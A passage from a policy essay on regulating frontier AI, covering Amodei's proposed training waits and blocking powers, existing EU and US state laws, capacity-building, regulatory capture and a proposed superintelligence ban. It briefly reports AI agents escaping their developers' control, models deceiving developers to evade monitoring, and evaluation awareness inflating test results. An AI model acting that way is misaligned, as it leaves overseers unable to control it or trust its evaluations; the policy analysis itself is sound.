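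He favours faster approval for medicines and other products that AI helps to create. Drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system, and he fears that large numbers of AI-designed medicines would overwhelm it. One can therefore be precautionary about a frontier model and much more willing to experiment with its products.

The second and fifth principles give a regulator the power that embedded evaluators lack. They also create the risk of arbitrary or political decisions. Amodei would limit that risk through a well-defined administrative process. But a good process might take weeks, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. A regulator would probably need to stop a run immediately and justify the decision afterwards.

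Amodei would keep existing liability alongside the new rules, so a company could not escape a lawsuit just by complying with them. This resembles the combination of testing and liability that Guerreiro and colleagues found to work, except that Amodei would make companies pay when they had failed to take reasonable care, so the victims of a careful company's accident might still bear the loss.

AI help was already making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' account of METR's findings. If a rule made researchers wait 90 days before using a new model, they could still use the previous one. If the new model would make their research 1.5 times as fast, 90 days of work with the previous model would take 60 with the new one, so the wait sets them back 30 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the wait sets them back 81 days. The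 rule therefore works as a speed limit should, delaying research most when self-improvement is fastest.

Over the six generations Häggström imagines, waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. If each model speeds up research only 1.5 times, the actual delay is four to six months, short of the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. On the same assumption, Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay the work by less than a month in total. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits would still let progress accelerate dramatically, as Common Dreams reports. This calculation supports his claim for modest improvements, but not for the sudden ones that people fear most.

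A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Embedded evaluators could watch for this only if they could see how the models are built, and model architecture is among the things METR is not allowed to examine.

### Duties already in law

Congress has passed none of these principles. The laws that do exist mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

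| Place | Main duties for frontier developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement by the European Commission in August 2026 |
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
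| New York (RAISE Act) | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Duties take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Transparency about safety, as Amodei describes the law | Passed in 2026 |

The European law goes furthest, because the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) explains that under the code a developer writes a detailed safety framework and a separate report on each model, some of which go to the European AI Office. The American state laws require much less detail, and developers were already publishing similar frameworks voluntarily. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

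The most important recent change in Europe postponed other duties, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. In New York, developers had to register from November, before their main duties began.

California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves a large gap for incidents without injuries, which are the ones a regulator could learn from with the least harm. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, it counts only in narrower circumstances, such as when the model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore not have been required to report many of the more than 80 losses of control that it disclosed to the state.

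Employees can fill part of this gap, but the law protects them unevenly. Winter and Bullock note that SB 53's special protection for warnings about catastrophic risk covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. To be protected, an engineer who happened to notice agents exchanging messages might have to show that the company had broken some other law. A bipartisan federal bill would protect anyone who reports a substantial and specific danger to the right agency, even when no law has been broken.

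Mowshowitz doubts that the required documents have much effect. A company that wanted to mislead could write a risk report that satisfied the rule and revealed little. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a different one for its real decisions. He finds the same weakness in compulsory tests, because the main laboratories already test their models, and another test changes nothing unless somebody must act on a bad result. Amodei's blocking power addresses this in principle, but it will work only if the law also specifies which results count as bad.

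### Building capacity before writing rules

*Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, before the summer's agent attacks, offers a middle way between the two approaches. Winter and Bullock start from the possibility that within ten years AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what AI systems that powerful will be able to do, so detailed rules written now would probably be wrong. But a technology with great military value will eventually need some government oversight, and governments take years to hire experts and build secure channels for information. Winter and Bullock therefore argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to write good ones quickly.

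Their proposals include reports to government, independent audits, whistleblower protection, official testing and sharing results between allies. They estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would spend almost unlimited public money on such measures, since even a 5 per cent chance of improving a transition this large would justify the expense. This argument applies only to money, and they remain wary of any measure that would hold back innovation.

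Delaying regulation has an option value in this scheme, as delay does in Arrow and Fisher's model, but here society keeps the option to regulate later. The developer goes on experimenting, and the government learns from the reports. Both lose very little if AI turns out to be harmless.

Winter and Bullock illustrate the danger of rigid rules with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, and they recommend "if-then" rules that apply only when a specified event occurs. For example, a government could decide that if a model takes over AISI's hardest simulated network, its developer must restrict access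 until defenders have had time to prepare.

The plan depends on the government noticing the danger in time and having the power to act when it does. Information alone would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July. Abilities can also appear suddenly, as they did in AISI's network simulation. An agency that began drafting its response after the trigger would start too late, so the response has to be law beforehand.

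Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough once dire risks to the public appear. Seven months later, Bullock agreed with many of Amodei's proposals, which include a power to block training. The two positions now look more like successive stages than rivals, with information and expert staff coming first and the power to stop coming later. Supporters of this sequence still disagree with strict precautionists about how much evidence should be required to move from the first stage to the second.

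### Queues, incumbents and regulatory capture

Sacks compares compulsory testing to the American offices that issue driving licences, which are known for long queues. According to the website Freedom Bunker, he said in August 2026 that waiting for models to be tested would slow the country "horribly", and that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products. He also predicts regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules and use them to keep out competitors.

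Queues are a real danger, and they grow faster than most people expect. Suppose a new model reaches the regulator every five weeks on average and a test takes four weeks on average, with both varying at random. The regulator can keep up, but the average model spends 20 weeks waiting and being tested. A second testing team would cut this to just under five weeks. The delay that Sacks fears therefore comes mostly from too little staff. This supports building capacity early, as Winter and Bullock recommend, rather than passing a testing law and funding the testers later.

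The fixed cost of testing favours large companies. A $5 million test takes a quarter of the annual revenue of a company that earns $20 million, but only 0.01 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Anthropic replies that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers. An exemption protects most start-ups, but not a challenger about to reach the frontier, which is the competitor an incumbent has most reason to fear. Public funding for a company's first tests would reduce the problem without letting a dangerous model through.

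Some evidence supports the suspicion of capture. Bullock says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Sacks, who wants far less regulation than Bullock, also accuses Amodei of ignoring what his lobbyists do. Bullock proposes a fair test, which is to write the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

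Karpf complains more broadly that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they become inconvenient. He wrote in September, when Amodei's plan relied more on agreement within the industry. Amodei now says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company could put the public at risk by defecting. This answers Karpf in principle, but the abandoned February pledge is a reason to wait for the law before giving Anthropic credit.

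That law may not come soon. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto new AI regulation, so supporters would need enough votes to override the veto. Until then, the company paying for an American training run keeps most of the power to stop it.

### A ban, and competition with China

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reject supervised experimentation at the frontier. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. In support of their side, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, as Common Dreams summarises it, that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. A regulator who judges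 models one by one will therefore approve some that are unsafe, and companies could then carry on with official approval.

This is the hardest objection for a system of testing to answer, because evaluation awareness and rare failures both make test results look better than they should. But a ban needs tests too, since inspectors must use the same imperfect measures to decide whether a model in training is approaching the forbidden level. The advantage of a ban is that it can set the limit well below the dangerous level, which leaves room for error. The disadvantage is that researchers can't study models above the limit, and any benefits from those models are lost. The bill's temporary pause would avoid much of that loss if researchers kept access to current models.

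President Trump argues that strict rules would help China catch up. Amodei accepts the concern and proposes blocking the sale of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights and methods from theft. If these controls lengthen the American lead, companies can use more of that time to work on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is already large enough for reasonable precautions.

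Even a 90-day wait uses up little of a lead of many months, so the objection applies mainly to an indefinite pause by the United States alone. Faster release can also help competitors, because the Chinese companies that try to copy Claude's abilities can copy only from models they can access. Delaying public release while research continues inside a secure laboratory therefore slows the copying more than it slows the research.
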